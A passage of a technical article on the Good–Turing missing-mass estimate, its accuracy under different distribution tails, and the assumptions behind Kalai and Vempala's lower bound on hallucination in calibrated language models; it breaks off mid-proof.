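For the missing mass, γ equals the bias of the Good–Turing estimate, so γ is at most 1/*n* and the mean squared error is at most 3.5/*n*. This bound is nearly six times Skorski's figure, but the theorem covers many other cases, such as the missing mass of a category chosen in advance (for example, birthdays within a larger collection of facts). The estimate is then the number of singletons in the category divided by the total number of draws, and its mean squared error is again of order 1/*n*.

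The estimate can be badly wrong if someone uses the same sample to choose the category. Feldman and colleagues construct a case in which the category consists of the singletons, provided the sample passes a certain check. Every item in the category has then appeared, so the category's missing mass is zero. But the estimate counts every singleton, so for *n* draws from *n* equally likely items it is about 0.37. The share of the sample in the category is still an accurate estimate of the category's total probability, so checking that share would not reveal the error.

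Feldman and colleagues point out that this could matter for a deployed language model that declines some prompts using a filter trained on the same data as the model, because the facts it still answers about are then a category chosen from the sample. For a rule that selects one of *L* categories, the mean squared error is at most of order (ln *L* + 1)/*n*, so choosing from a short list adds little error.

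### Whether another estimator could do better

McAllester and Schapire consider reducing the estimate's bias by subtracting *N*₂ divided by the number of pairs of draws, which is also the second term of Lee and Böhme's series. This reduces the bias from order 1/*n* to order 1/*n*², but they conclude that it brings no significant gain. The bias is already far smaller than the chance variation, which is of order 1/√*n*.

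More radical alternatives are hard to compare, because almost any estimator is best for some distribution. One that always gives zero, for example, is exactly right whenever the sample includes every type of item in the urn. Statisticians therefore often judge an estimator by its mean squared error on its worst distribution, and call the smallest worst-case value that any estimator can achieve the minimax risk. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the minimax risk for the missing mass is at least 0.25/*n*. No estimator can therefore improve on the 1/*n* rate, and one that reached 0.25/*n* would reduce Good–Turing's worst-case typical error by only about 36%. The room for improvement may be smaller still, since Feldman and colleagues describe the bounds from Rajaraman and colleagues and from a 2018 paper by Acharya and colleagues as nearly tight.

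A result about the worst case and large samples doesn't rule out improvements in other cases. While studying how often a classifier errs on cases outside its training set, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005) derived a bound on the missing mass that is stronger for small samples than earlier bounds based on Good–Turing estimates. This advantage is unlikely to matter for language models because their training sets are so large.

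### Estimating the whole distribution

*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) claims to beat Good–Turing, but on a different problem, estimating the probability of each item separately given a list of all the items that could occur. It scores an estimate by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the average logarithm of the ratio between an item's true and estimated probabilities. An estimator's regret is the most by which its score can exceed the best score possible for someone who knew all the probabilities in the distribution but not which item had which.

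Their method follows the reasoning behind Good's general formula, but it replaces the raw ratio of neighbouring counts with a fitted model. It finds the spread of probabilities across items that makes the observed counts most likely, then uses Bayes's theorem to assign a probability to each count. This does the smoothing that Good had to do by hand. Up to logarithmic factors, the method's regret is at most of order *n*^(−2/3), and no estimator can achieve a better rate. They compare it with a version of Good–Turing that switches to raw frequencies for common items. Unless the list of possible items is short, that version's regret is at least of order 1/√(*n* log *n*), whatever cutoff it uses for common items.

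The theorem's upper bound contains a logarithmic factor raised to the fourteenth power, so it gives no useful figure for samples of realistic size. The experiments are better evidence of a practical gain, because the new method consistently did better than Good–Turing on simulated data, English text and surnames from the US Census.

This is consistent with the minimax results for the missing mass, because a score for the whole distribution depends on the probabilities assigned at every count, while the hallucination bound requires only the total probability of the unseen facts. A better way of dividing probability among individual facts would not change that bound.

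## Effect of the distribution's tail on the estimate

For a million draws, the guarantee allows the singleton fraction to overstate the missing mass by about half a percentage point. An error that large hardly matters if the missing mass is 20%, but it makes the estimate nearly useless if the missing mass is 0.1%. For any fixed distribution, the missing mass falls towards zero as the sample grows, because every item is eventually drawn, so the estimate stays informative only if its error falls faster than the missing mass.

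The Good–Turing estimate depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how probability declines among its rarest items. When the tail is heavy, as in a power law, the rare items together keep a large share of the probability, but when it is light, as in a geometric distribution, their share quickly vanishes.

The right measure is relative error, the difference between the estimate and the true value divided by the true value. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, point out that the plain difference is too easy a test for large samples. An estimator that always gives zero passes it because the missing mass approaches zero, but its relative error is always 100%. Mossel and Ohannessian add a practical reason from older language models, which scored a sentence by the logarithm of its probability. Underestimating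 an unseen phrase's probability by a factor of ten lowers the score by the same amount however rare the phrase is.

### How fast the missing mass shrinks

In a geometric distribution with ratio 1/2, the first item has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A sample of *n* draws almost certainly contains the items much more probable than 1/*n* and probably none of those much less probable. Singletons come mainly from the few items in between. Doubling the sample moves this range one item further along, and because each item is half as probable as the one before, the expected counts in the range stay the same. The expected number of singletons therefore stays near 1/ln 2, or 1.44, whether the sample has a thousand draws or a billion, and the expected missing mass is about 1.44/*n*.

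An estimate based on one or two singletons is erratic. About 19% of large samples from this distribution contain no singletons, so the estimate is zero even though infinitely many items are missing. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, proved that for geometric distributions with a small enough ratio, the estimate is zero with at least some fixed positive probability at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

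In a power law, the probability of the *x*th item is proportional to *x*^(−1/α) for some α between 0 and 1, and a larger α means a heavier tail. Neighbouring rare items have almost equal probabilities, so many of them lie near 1/*n*, and their number grows with the sample. The number of items with a probability of at least 1/*n* is proportional to *n*^α, and the numbers of distinct items and singletons in the sample grow at the same rate. The singleton fraction and the missing mass therefore both fall like *n*^(α−1). With α = 3/4, which Ohannessian and Dahleh chose to resemble word frequencies, a sample has to grow ten-thousandfold to cut the missing mass to a tenth.

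The table compares the geometric distribution with two power laws and a tail that lies between them. The relative error is the root-mean-square error divided by the expected missing mass. The mean squared error in the Poisson model is (*N*₁ + 2*N*₂)/*n*², with *N*₁ and *N*₂ replaced by their expected values.

| Probability of item *x* is proportional to | Singletons, 10,000 draws | Singletons, 100 million draws | Relative error, 10,000 draws | Relative error, 100 million draws |
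|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−*x*), geometric | 1.4 | 1.4 | 118% | 118% |
| 2^(−√*x*) | 35 | 74 | 23% | 16% |
| *x*^(−2), power law with α = 1/2 | 69 | 6,910 | 15% | 1.5% |
| *x*^(−4/3), power law with α = 3/4 | 1,040 | 1,040,000 | 3.5% | 0.11% |

For the geometric distribution with ratio 1/2, the typical error is larger than the missing mass at every sample size. With a ratio of 0.99, a sample contains about 100 singletons on average and the relative error is about 14%. Many users would accept that error, but more data will not reduce it.

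These growth rates assume infinitely many items. For a finite list, they can hold only until the sample begins to exhaust it. Kalai and Vempala give an example of a world with finitely many facts whose probabilities follow a power law. If there are a billion facts and the *x*th has a probability proportional to 1/*x*, the expected missing mass is about 12% after a billion draws, 2.8% after ten billion, and 0.008% after a hundred billion.

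The law for distinct items also determines how many attempts it takes to keep finding new ones. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) applies it to AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and retrain on those that pass. If the probabilities of generating each valid discovery follow a power law with α = 3/4, doubling the number of distinct discoveries takes about 2.5 times as many attempts.

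### Shares of distinct items and shares of draws

Kalai and Vempala consider the objection that hardly any fact would appear only once in training data that covers the whole web. They reply in part that under power laws, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, even as the data grow. This is true as a fraction of distinct items, since Ohannessian and Dahleh prove that the number of singletons divided by the number of distinct items tends to α.

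The hallucination bound, however, uses the number of singletons divided by the number of draws, which tends to zero as the sample grows. With α = 3/4, about three quarters of the distinct items are singletons after both 10,000 and 100 million draws. Over that range, singletons fall from 10.4% to 1.04% of draws, because repeats of items already seen make up a growing share of the sample. If the facts follow a fixed power law, the lower bound declines as the training data grow, so a constant share of entities that appear only once doesn't imply a constant hallucination rate.

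The missing mass tends to zero even for the heaviest possible tails. Ben-Hamou and colleagues describe the limiting case α = 1, in which nearly all the distinct items in a large sample are singletons. The missing mass then falls more slowly than any negative power of *n*. If the probability of item *x* is proportional to 1/(*x* ln² *x*), for example, the missing mass falls like 1/ln *n*, so halving it requires squaring the number of draws.

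The stable share of distinct items provides an estimate of α. It is about 0.50 for the newspaper words in Good's paper, 0.48 for Macaulay's nouns and 0.72 for the chess openings. If newspaper vocabulary follows a power law, a sample a hundred times as long as Good's should have a missing mass of about 0.7%, compared with 7% for his. One sample can't confirm the power law, because it lacks the rarest words.

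Ohannessian and Dahleh reinterpret the Good–Turing estimate as a calculation in two steps. The first divides singletons by distinct items to estimate α, and the second multiplies the result by distinct items divided by draws, which gives the singleton fraction. Under a power law, a steadier estimate of α can therefore replace the one from the first step. In one of their simulations, they split the sample into about √*n* blocks, computed the ratio of singletons to distinct items in each, and averaged these ratios. The average fluctuated much less than the ratio for the whole sample.

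### Tails for which the relative error vanishes

Ohannessian and Dahleh proved that the ratio of the estimate to the missing mass tends to 1 for distributions with power-law tails. Their theorem also covers tails that differ from a power law by a slowly changing factor, such as a logarithm.

The additive guarantee implies relative accuracy only if α is greater than 1/2, because its margin shrinks like 1/√*n* while the missing mass shrinks like *n*^(α−1). Ohannessian and Dahleh instead adapted McAllester and Ortiz's method, replacing its worst-case allowance for chance variation with the much smaller variation that a power law produces. They found that the probability of the missing mass differing from its expected value by more than a fraction δ of that value is at most of order exp(−*b*δ²*n*^α), where *b* depends on the distribution. For a pure power law, relative accuracy thus depends on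 *n*^α, roughly the number of distinct items in the sample, instead of on *n*.

Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) showed in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* that, under a power law, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks like *n*^(−α/2), and that no estimator can converge faster on every power law. One would expect this rate, because the number of singletons grows like *n*^α and varies by about its square root. Good–Turing achieves it without using the value of α.

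Ben-Hamou and colleagues extended the result to some lighter tails. They require that the expected number of singletons grow without limit, and that the expected number of items seen twice stay below a fixed multiple of it. Mossel and Ohannessian note that the first condition alone is enough. The tail 2^(−√*x*) meets this condition, but its singletons increase only in proportion to log *n*. Although the estimate converges for this tail, reaching a relative error of 1% would take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ draws.

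*Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) proves a similar result for samples in which each draw can show several features at once, as a document can contain several facts. The ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass again tends to 1 when the distribution has a heavy tail, and no estimator achieves this without some assumption about the distribution.

### No estimator works for every distribution

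No better estimator can remove the failure seen for geometric tails. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that for every estimator there is a distribution on which the relative error does not tend to zero as the sample grows. They proved this by constructing pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample but have clearly different missing masses.

The construction starts from the geometric distribution with ratio 1/2. The most common item, A, keeps its probability of 1/2. Every later item is split into a pair, with one member getting a quarter of the original item's probability and the other getting three quarters. Which member gets the larger share can be chosen separately for each pair.

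The first pair, B and C, has a total probability of 1/4. In one version of the distribution, B has probability 1/16 and C has 3/16, and in the other these are swapped. The remaining items have a total probability of 1/4 in both versions. Suppose 13 draws produce only As and Bs, with at least one of each. The missing mass is the probability of C plus that of the remaining items, which is 7/16 in the first version and 5/16 in the second.

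The missing masses in the two cases differ by a factor of 7/5. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it must give the same estimate in both cases, and its relative error must be at least one sixth in at least one of them.

Mossel and Ohannessian then have to show that such samples are common enough to matter. They use a coupling, a way of generating two samples together so that each, taken alone, follows its own distribution. Each joint draw does one of the following:

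| Item in first sample | Item in second sample | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/2 |
| B | B | 1/16 |
| C | C | 1/16 |
| C | B | 1/8 |
| a later item | a later item, chosen independently | 1/4 |

Adding up the rows gives C a probability of 3/16 in the first sample and B a probability of 3/16 in the second, as the two versions require. If all 13 joint draws come from the top two rows and include both, the samples are identical and contain only A and B. The probability of this is about 0.04%.

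The same argument works for 26 draws, 52 draws and so on. Each time, the next pair replaces B and C, and the sample contains all the earlier items. Each pair has half the probability of the one before, but the sample is twice as large, so the chance of getting such identical samples does not approach zero. Mossel and Ohannessian show that it is always at least 1 in 5,000.

Suppose an estimator had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large error under each version. The two chances would add up to less than 1 in 5,000, so for some of these shared samples the estimator would have to be accurate under both versions, which is impossible. The chance of a large error must therefore be at least 1 in 10,000 under at least one version. Mossel and Ohannessian fix that version of the pair, then repeat the argument with the next pair and the next sample size. The argument doesn't depend on how later pairs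 are arranged, so the earlier failures remain. This produces a single distribution on which the estimator fails in this way at every sample size in the sequence.

The theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, so an estimator could still do well on nearly every sample. The proof works for errors of up to one sixth, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the best constants. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that enough data will make the relative error small for every distribution.

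Ayed and colleagues give a simpler proof that explains the difficulty differently. They draw the distribution at random from a Dirichlet process, which produces distributions with tails about as light as a geometric distribution's. Even someone who knew this process exactly and made the best possible use of the sample would have about the same relative uncertainty about the missing mass at every large sample size.

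Mossel and Ohannessian show that one can learn the missing mass in relative error if the distribution is known to be exactly geometric, with the items numbered in order. One can estimate the ratio from the average of the numbers drawn, then use it to calculate the probability of every missing item. The common items therefore give information about the rare ones. When the items are split into pairs, they no longer do, and no estimator can learn the missing mass in relative error, even one designed specifically for the split distributions. Arbitrary facts also have no formula for calculating the probabilities of rare facts from those of common ones.

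### When the singleton fraction is too small for a bound

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination is the singleton fraction minus several terms, one of which allows for the error of the estimate. They reserve a third of the total failure probability δ for this error, so the term is √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*). At 99% confidence it is 6.2/√*n*, which they round up to 7/√*n*. If the singleton fraction is smaller than this term, the lower bound is negative and the theorem gives no information about the hallucination rate.

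A positive bound therefore needs more than 6.2√*n* singletons, which is 6,200 for a million draws and 6.2 million for a trillion. Since 6.2 million is only 0.0006% of a trillion, the term matters in very large collections only for kinds of fact that rarely appear exactly once. It can matter a great deal in smaller samples. For Good's moths, the term is 5%, while the singleton fraction is only 0.2%.

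The tail determines whether collecting more data will help the singleton fraction exceed the 1/√*n* term. For a power law with α = 3/4, this takes about 1,300 draws, and with α = 0.6, about 440 million. With α = 1/2, it never happens, because the singleton fraction is about 0.69/√*n* and shrinks at the same rate as the term. For the geometric distribution, the singleton fraction shrinks faster than the term, so collecting more data makes the fraction even smaller by comparison.

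The cases α = 1/2 and the geometric distribution fail for different reasons. For α = 1/2 the estimate itself is good. By Skorski's formula, its typical relative error after a million draws is under 5%. The problem is that the guarantee has to cover distributions with much larger errors. Ben-Hamou and colleagues derive a bound that avoids this by adjusting to the counts in the sample. In the Poisson model, for every distribution,

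*M* ≥ [*N*₁ − √(2(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂) ln(1/δ)) − 4 ln(1/δ)] / *n*

This lower bound and a similar upper bound both hold with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For α = 1/2, the expected counts in a million draws are 691 singletons and 173 items seen twice. Those counts give a missing-mass estimate of 0.069% and a lower bound of 0.056% at 99% confidence. Kalai and Vempala's term for the same sample is 0.62%, about nine times the estimate.

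A bound of this kind could replace the worst-case term in the hallucination theorem, since Kalai and Vempala use that term only to relate the singleton fraction to the missing mass. It would still need about 50 singletons to give a lower bound above zero at 99% confidence, whatever the number of draws. A geometric distribution with ratio 1/2 yields one or two singletons on average, however large the training collection is.

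## Assumptions behind the hallucination bound

The singleton fraction estimates the total probability of items absent from the training collection. To derive a lower bound on the rate of false statements from this estimate, Kalai and Vempala make further assumptions about what counts as a fact, how the model relates to its training data, and what no learner could infer from that data. The bound applies to a real language model only to the extent that these assumptions hold for it.

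### Documents, factoids and a random world

The bound assumes a finite set of factoids, which are plausible pieces of information that may be true or false. Each document states at most one factoid, and many documents can state the same one in different words. A document that states none, such as a poem, counts as stating an "empty" factoid, which is always true. The distribution of human-written documents therefore defines a probability distribution *p* over factoids, where *p*(*y*) is the chance that the next document states *y*. The training data are *n* independent draws from the distribution of documents. The trained model also produces documents, so it defines its own distribution over factoids, *g*.

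Suppose there are 101 factoids, not counting the empty one. One true fact has probability 0.5 and appears in the training data. Two more true facts, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, do not appear in it, and the other 98 factoids are false. Kalai and Vempala's four sets are then as follows.

| Set | Contents | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *F*, facts | factoids with a positive probability under *p* | 3 |
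| *H*, hallucinations | all other factoids | 98 |
| *O*, observed | factoids stated in the training data | 1 |
| *U*, unobserved | factoids absent from the training data | 100 |

The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, so every observed factoid is a fact and every hallucination is unobserved. The missing mass is *p*(*U*), here 0.5. The hallucination rate is *g*(*H*), the probability that the model's next document states a false factoid.

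The singleton fraction and the hallucination rate are both shares of all documents, including those that state no factoid. If a tenth of documents report someone's lunch, and half of those report a lunch that no other document mentions, the singleton fraction is 5%. The bound then applies to about 5% of everything the model writes, or half of its statements about lunch if it mentions lunch as often as people do.

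Kalai and Vempala define a fact as something that people might write. They chose this definition for simplicity and note that truth can be defined separately without changing the results. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the definition involves no semantic notion of truth. If the documents come from Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The choice of definition makes little difference for a factoid such as what a stranger ate for lunch, because a random guess is almost certainly wrong under either one.

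The bound applies to a model that generates text without a prompt, or equivalently from the same fixed prompt every time. Prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. A model doesn't need to invent facts if the prompt already contains them all, but a prompt about the "15 Elves of San Salami" may have no true completion.

The bound also assumes that the "world", a probability distribution *p*, is random. No lower bound could hold for a single fixed world, because some program outputs exactly that world's distribution without looking at any data. Kalai and Vempala therefore suppose that a higher-level distribution first picks *p*, and *p* then generates the training data. The learning algorithm can have unlimited computing power, and its designer can know the higher-level distribution, but the algorithm gets information about the particular *p* only from the training data. Many worlds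 could have produced the same data, and the theorem holds with high probability over worlds and training sets together. The random choice of *p* represents uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, so the theorem doesn't require the facts themselves to arise by chance.

### Calibration as averaging

To define calibration, Kalai and Vempala sort the factoids into groups and replace each factoid's probability with the average for its group. A factoid in group *B* gets *p*(*B*)/|*B*|, where |*B*| is the number of factoids in the group. They call the result a coarsening of *p*, and a model is calibrated if *g* equals such a coarsening for some choice of groups. This is calibration in the sense used for weather forecasts, since the model gives each factoid the true average probability of its group.

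In the example, suppose we leave the seen fact on its own and put the other 100 factoids in one group. The group has a total probability of 0.5, so each member gets 0.005. A model with this distribution states the seen fact half the time and hallucinates 49% of the time, because each of the 98 false factoids has probability 0.005. The remaining 1% of its output consists of unseen facts.

This model is calibrated but far from the truth. The standard measure of how far is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of items. It also equals half the sum of the differences for individual items:

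½ Σ |*p*(*y*) − *g*(*y*)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Here it is 0.49, because the model gives the set of false factoids a probability of 0.49 and *p* gives it a probability of 0.

Miscalibration compares *g* with a coarsened version of *p* instead of with *p* itself. The groups come from the model, and each contains the factoids to which the model gives the same probability. The total variation distance then simplifies to

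Mis = ½ Σ |*p*(*B*) − *g*(*B*)|

with one term for each group. The table applies this to six models of the same world.

| Model | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of *p* | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to the seen fact, 0.25 to each unseen fact | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to the seen fact, 0.005 to each other factoid | 0 | 49% |
| Equal probability for all 101 factoids | 0 | 97% |
| 0.8 to the seen fact, 0.002 to each other factoid | 0.3 | 19.6% |
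| Only ever states the seen fact | 0.5 | 0 |

Calibration alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate, since two of the calibrated models never do. But to build the one that gives 0.25 to each unseen fact, a learner would have to pick the two true factoids out of 100, and a random pick has a 1 in 4,950 chance of being right. Regularity, defined below, is the assumption that the learner can do no better than such a guess. The model that only repeats the seen fact avoids hallucination without needing a lucky guess, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass.

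Grouping factoids by equal probability is impractical, because a real model gives nearly every factoid a slightly different probability. Each factoid would then be its own group, and miscalibration would become the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. Tiny differences among the 100 values of 0.005 would raise that model's miscalibration from 0 to 0.49. Kalai and Vempala therefore group factoids with similar probabilities, choosing the boundaries so that each group accounts for roughly the same share of the model's output. They also consider groups whose probabilities lie within a fixed percentage of one another. Their theorem allows any grouping that depends only on the model's probabilities.

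Grouping too coarsely causes the opposite problem, a high miscalibration score for a calibrated model. With a single group, the score becomes the distance from a uniform distribution, and an exact copy of *p* scores 0.97 in the example. This contradicts Kalai and Vempala's statement that the score is zero exactly when the model is calibrated, whatever the number of groups. The theorem still holds, because an inflated miscalibration score only weakens the lower bound.

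Kalai and Vempala explain that it is difficult to base the theorem on log-loss, the prediction score that pretraining minimizes, because a model can have a good log-loss and almost never hallucinate. Suppose any model that hallucinates is changed to output the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behave as before. The new model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its log-loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. The change does make the model miscalibrated, because "yay" doesn't make up 99% of what people write.

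### Meanings instead of tokens

Researchers usually measure a language model's calibration on tokens, by checking whether the words it predicts with 30% probability come next 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala object that trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated in this sense but rarely hallucinate, because they mostly produce gibberish instead of plausible statements. A factoid's probability also has to include every way of phrasing it, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer.

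Defining calibration over meanings solves this problem but makes calibration very hard to measure. Finding *g*(*y*) for one factoid means adding up the probabilities of all the documents that state it, and the number of these documents grows exponentially with their length. The true distribution *p* is also unknown. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable and suggest experiments on artificial data in which each fact has one fixed form.

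Miao and Kearns (2025) ran such experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Each fact about a film was a list of six entries, such as actor, director and year. They built the true distribution themselves, so they could compute miscalibration exactly. For cases where *p* is unknown, they propose a substitute that compares each group's share of the model's output with its share of the training data, and they state a version of the hallucination bound that uses it.

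That version can't be right as stated. A model that reproduces its training documents as often as they occur matches the training data perfectly, so its miscalibration under the substitute is zero. If half the training examples are singletons, the bound would imply that this model hallucinates about half the time, but it never hallucinates. The error arises because the groups depend on the data used in the test. The exact measure compares the model with *p*, so it counts the model's failure to assign probability to the missing mass.

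### Models after further training

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining. These models may not be calibrated, so the bound may not apply to them. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates.

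There is good reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident in its answers to some set of questions but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence on those questions would improve its log-loss, so training should already have made this simple correction. They prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no correction of this kind would improve its loss. They assume that pretraining finds these corrections, and have only partial theoretical support for that assumption.

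Their experiments mostly support the argument. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Many models with further training were not well calibrated and were typically overconfident. In one family, a model fine-tuned only on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between responses made its calibration much worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics, even in base models.

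This is indirect evidence for Kalai and Vempala's assumption because it tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on questions, whereas their definition compares the probability of a factoid in the model's unprompted output with its probability in human writing. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adds that earlier work had shown calibration over meanings only for short answers that require a single step.

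A miscalibrated model can still hallucinate. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the missing mass, so the lower bound can fall to zero for a badly miscalibrated model, and the actual hallucination rate can then be anything. Presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala argued that further training often harms calibration by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, which encourages confident guesses. Das and Srivastava find that, under nearly the same assumptions, a model that gives up calibration can eliminate hallucination only if it also stops making statements absent from its training data.

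Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small models on invented biographies and, late in training, repeated a small share of the examples several times to deliberately miscalibrate the models. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times cut hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, but late repetition increased it in two versions of GPT-2. Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible, but whether the rate falls depends on which outputs gain probability.

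### Sparsity

In the example, the averaging model's unseen statements are 98% false because false factoids greatly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala's sparsity assumption sets a limit on this ratio. For some number *s*, in every possible world,

|*F*| ≤ *e*^(−*s*) |*H*|

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" expresses the ratio of false to true factoids as an exponential because the number of possible false statements grows exponentially with the amount of detail. A person who eats one lunch on a given day could have eaten any of a thousand foods at any of a thousand places, which makes 999,999 false factoids for each true one. Plausible citations likewise far outnumber real ones. The set of factoids can exclude variants that blur the line between true and false, such as a citation that omits an author's middle name.

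The sparsity assumption excludes yes-or-no facts, for which a guess is right half the time. For the theorem to be useful, possible hallucinations must also far outnumber facts. At 99% confidence, Kalai and Vempala's original bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to hallucinations from the singleton fraction. This is 0.03 percentage points for lunches with a million possibilities, but 82 points for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for each right one. The bound therefore gives no information about birthdays at that confidence unless the singleton fraction is above 82%. At 90% confidence, the subtraction for birthdays is about 8 points.

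The allowance is very conservative. In the example with 101 factoids, it is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at 99% confidence, although the averaging model hallucinates 49% of the time. The later bound for questions has a much smaller allowance, so it works better for birthdays.

### Regular facts and regular probabilities

Sparsity limits how many unseen factoids are true, but a learner that could identify the true ones could still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and Vempala rule this out by assuming two conditions that hold given the training data: regular facts, meaning that every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, and regular probabilities, meaning that every unseen factoid has the same expected probability under *p*.

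The main example is the permuted power-law world. It picks a fixed number of facts at random from all the factoids, puts them in random order, and gives the *i*th fact a probability proportional to *i*^(−*k*). Setting *k* to 0 makes all facts equally common, and setting it to 1 gives a pattern often seen in word frequencies. The training data show which facts are common and how much probability is probably missing, but nothing distinguishes one unseen factoid from another, so both conditions hold. If the three facts in the 101-factoid example were picked this way, each of the 100 unseen factoids would have a 2% chance of being true.

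The facts can be regular even when the probabilities are not. This happens, for example, if all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true given the training data, but true ones about celebrities would appear in ten times as many documents as other true ones.

Regular probabilities are needed because a calibrated model can group unseen facts with seen ones. Suppose nine seen facts have probability 0.02 each and one unseen fact has 0.3. If the model assigns all ten their average probability, 0.048, the unseen fact gets less than a sixth of its true probability and the rest goes to the seen facts. A learner could do this by design only if it had information about which unseen factoid was so probable. Without the assumption of regular probabilities, the term Kalai and Vempala subtract to account for sparsity becomes *n* times as large. For a million training documents, the bound at 99% confidence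 would then be useful only if there were more than 300 million false factoids for each fact.

Exact regularity fails in simple cases. Once the training data include what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, any factoid that gives a different lunch for that person on that day is false. Kalai and Vempala therefore allow the most likely unseen factoid to be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one, and they relax the condition on probabilities in a similar way. This multiplies the allowance for sparsity by *r*.

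They illustrate this with a world in which each person, on each date, eats a random food for lunch at a random place, and all facts are equally probable. They show that *r* is at most the number of people times the number of dates, and it is usually much smaller. For example, suppose there are 100 people, 10 dates and a million possible lunches, and the training data include 500 of the 1,000 meals. This rules out every other possible lunch for those 500 meals, or about half of all unseen factoids. Each remaining factoid has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, twice the average for unseen factoids, so *r* is about 2. It reaches 1,000 only when a single meal is missing from the data.

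### Predictable and overlapping facts

Real lunches follow patterns, and the regularity assumption holds for only some of these patterns. If the most popular lunch in that world is ten times as likely as a typical one, *r* rises from 2 to about 20. With such mild predictability, the allowance at 99% confidence is still only about 0.6 percentage points, because there are so many possible lunches and therefore so many false factoids.

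One person who eats the same sandwich at the same place every day makes the bound useless for the whole collection, even if the other 99 people eat at random. Someone who has read about a few of those lunches can be nearly certain of the next one, while the average unseen factoid has a one in two million chance of being true, so *r* is about two million. Kalai and Vempala exclude such people from the set of factoids, and the bound then applies to everyone else. They add that models might hallucinate less if many people were this predictable, because a model could learn the habits. They exclude arithmetic for the same reason.

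The bound therefore covers only the arbitrary facts in a subject, and someone has to decide which facts those are. Kalai and Vempala also show that the theorem can give a separate bound for each of several types of fact, such as citations and social media posts, though with slightly larger error terms. But many real facts are partly predictable. A person's job may suggest where they eat without determining it, and no sharp line separates such facts from arbitrary ones.

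One fact can also imply another. If Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria. If both statements are in the set of factoids and only the one about Tuesday appears in the training data, the other is unseen but certain to be true. A model that outputs the unseen statement is making a correct inference. As with the predictable eater, including such a pair violates the regularity assumption, so one has to choose factoids that don't follow from one another.

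Overlap is harder to remove from documents, because a biography or a news report states many related facts at once. Kalai and Vempala assume one factoid per document partly for convenience, and say that they could allow sets of factoids with more notation. They also acknowledge that having several facts in a document could make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their lower bounds would not apply.

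## Proof that missing facts force fabrication

Kalai and Vempala put these assumptions together in one theorem and derive four corollaries from it. The simplest, Corollary 1, is for worlds whose facts are sparse and perfectly regular. It holds for any learning algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of world and training data,

*g*(*H*) ≥ singleton fraction − Mis − 3*e*^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

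The left side is the model's hallucination rate. To see how large the terms on the right are, suppose the world has a billion facts and 10¹⁵ false factoids, or a million for each fact, so *e*^(−*s*) is 10⁻⁶. The training collection has 100 million documents, 30 million of which state a fact that no other document states. At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
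| Singleton fraction | estimate of the missing mass | 0.3 |
| Mis | distance of the model from calibration | depends on the model |
| 3*e*^(−*s*)/δ | allowance for lucky guesses and for the effects of averaging | 0.0003 |
| √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*) | allowance for chance error in the estimate | 0.0006 |

The two allowances total about 0.0009, so *g*(*H*) ≥ 0.299 − Mis. A perfectly calibrated model trained on this collection would fabricate a fact in at least 29.9% of the documents it writes.

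### Where the missing mass can go

Let *q* be the coarsening of *p*, which is the true distribution after averaging within the model's groups. Since every false factoid is unseen, the hallucination rate is the probability that the model gives to unseen factoids, minus the part that lands on true ones:

*g*(*H*) = *g*(*U*) − *g*(*F*∩*U*)

Here *F*∩*U* is the set of unseen facts. Adding and subtracting *p*(*U*) and *q*(*U*) turns this into

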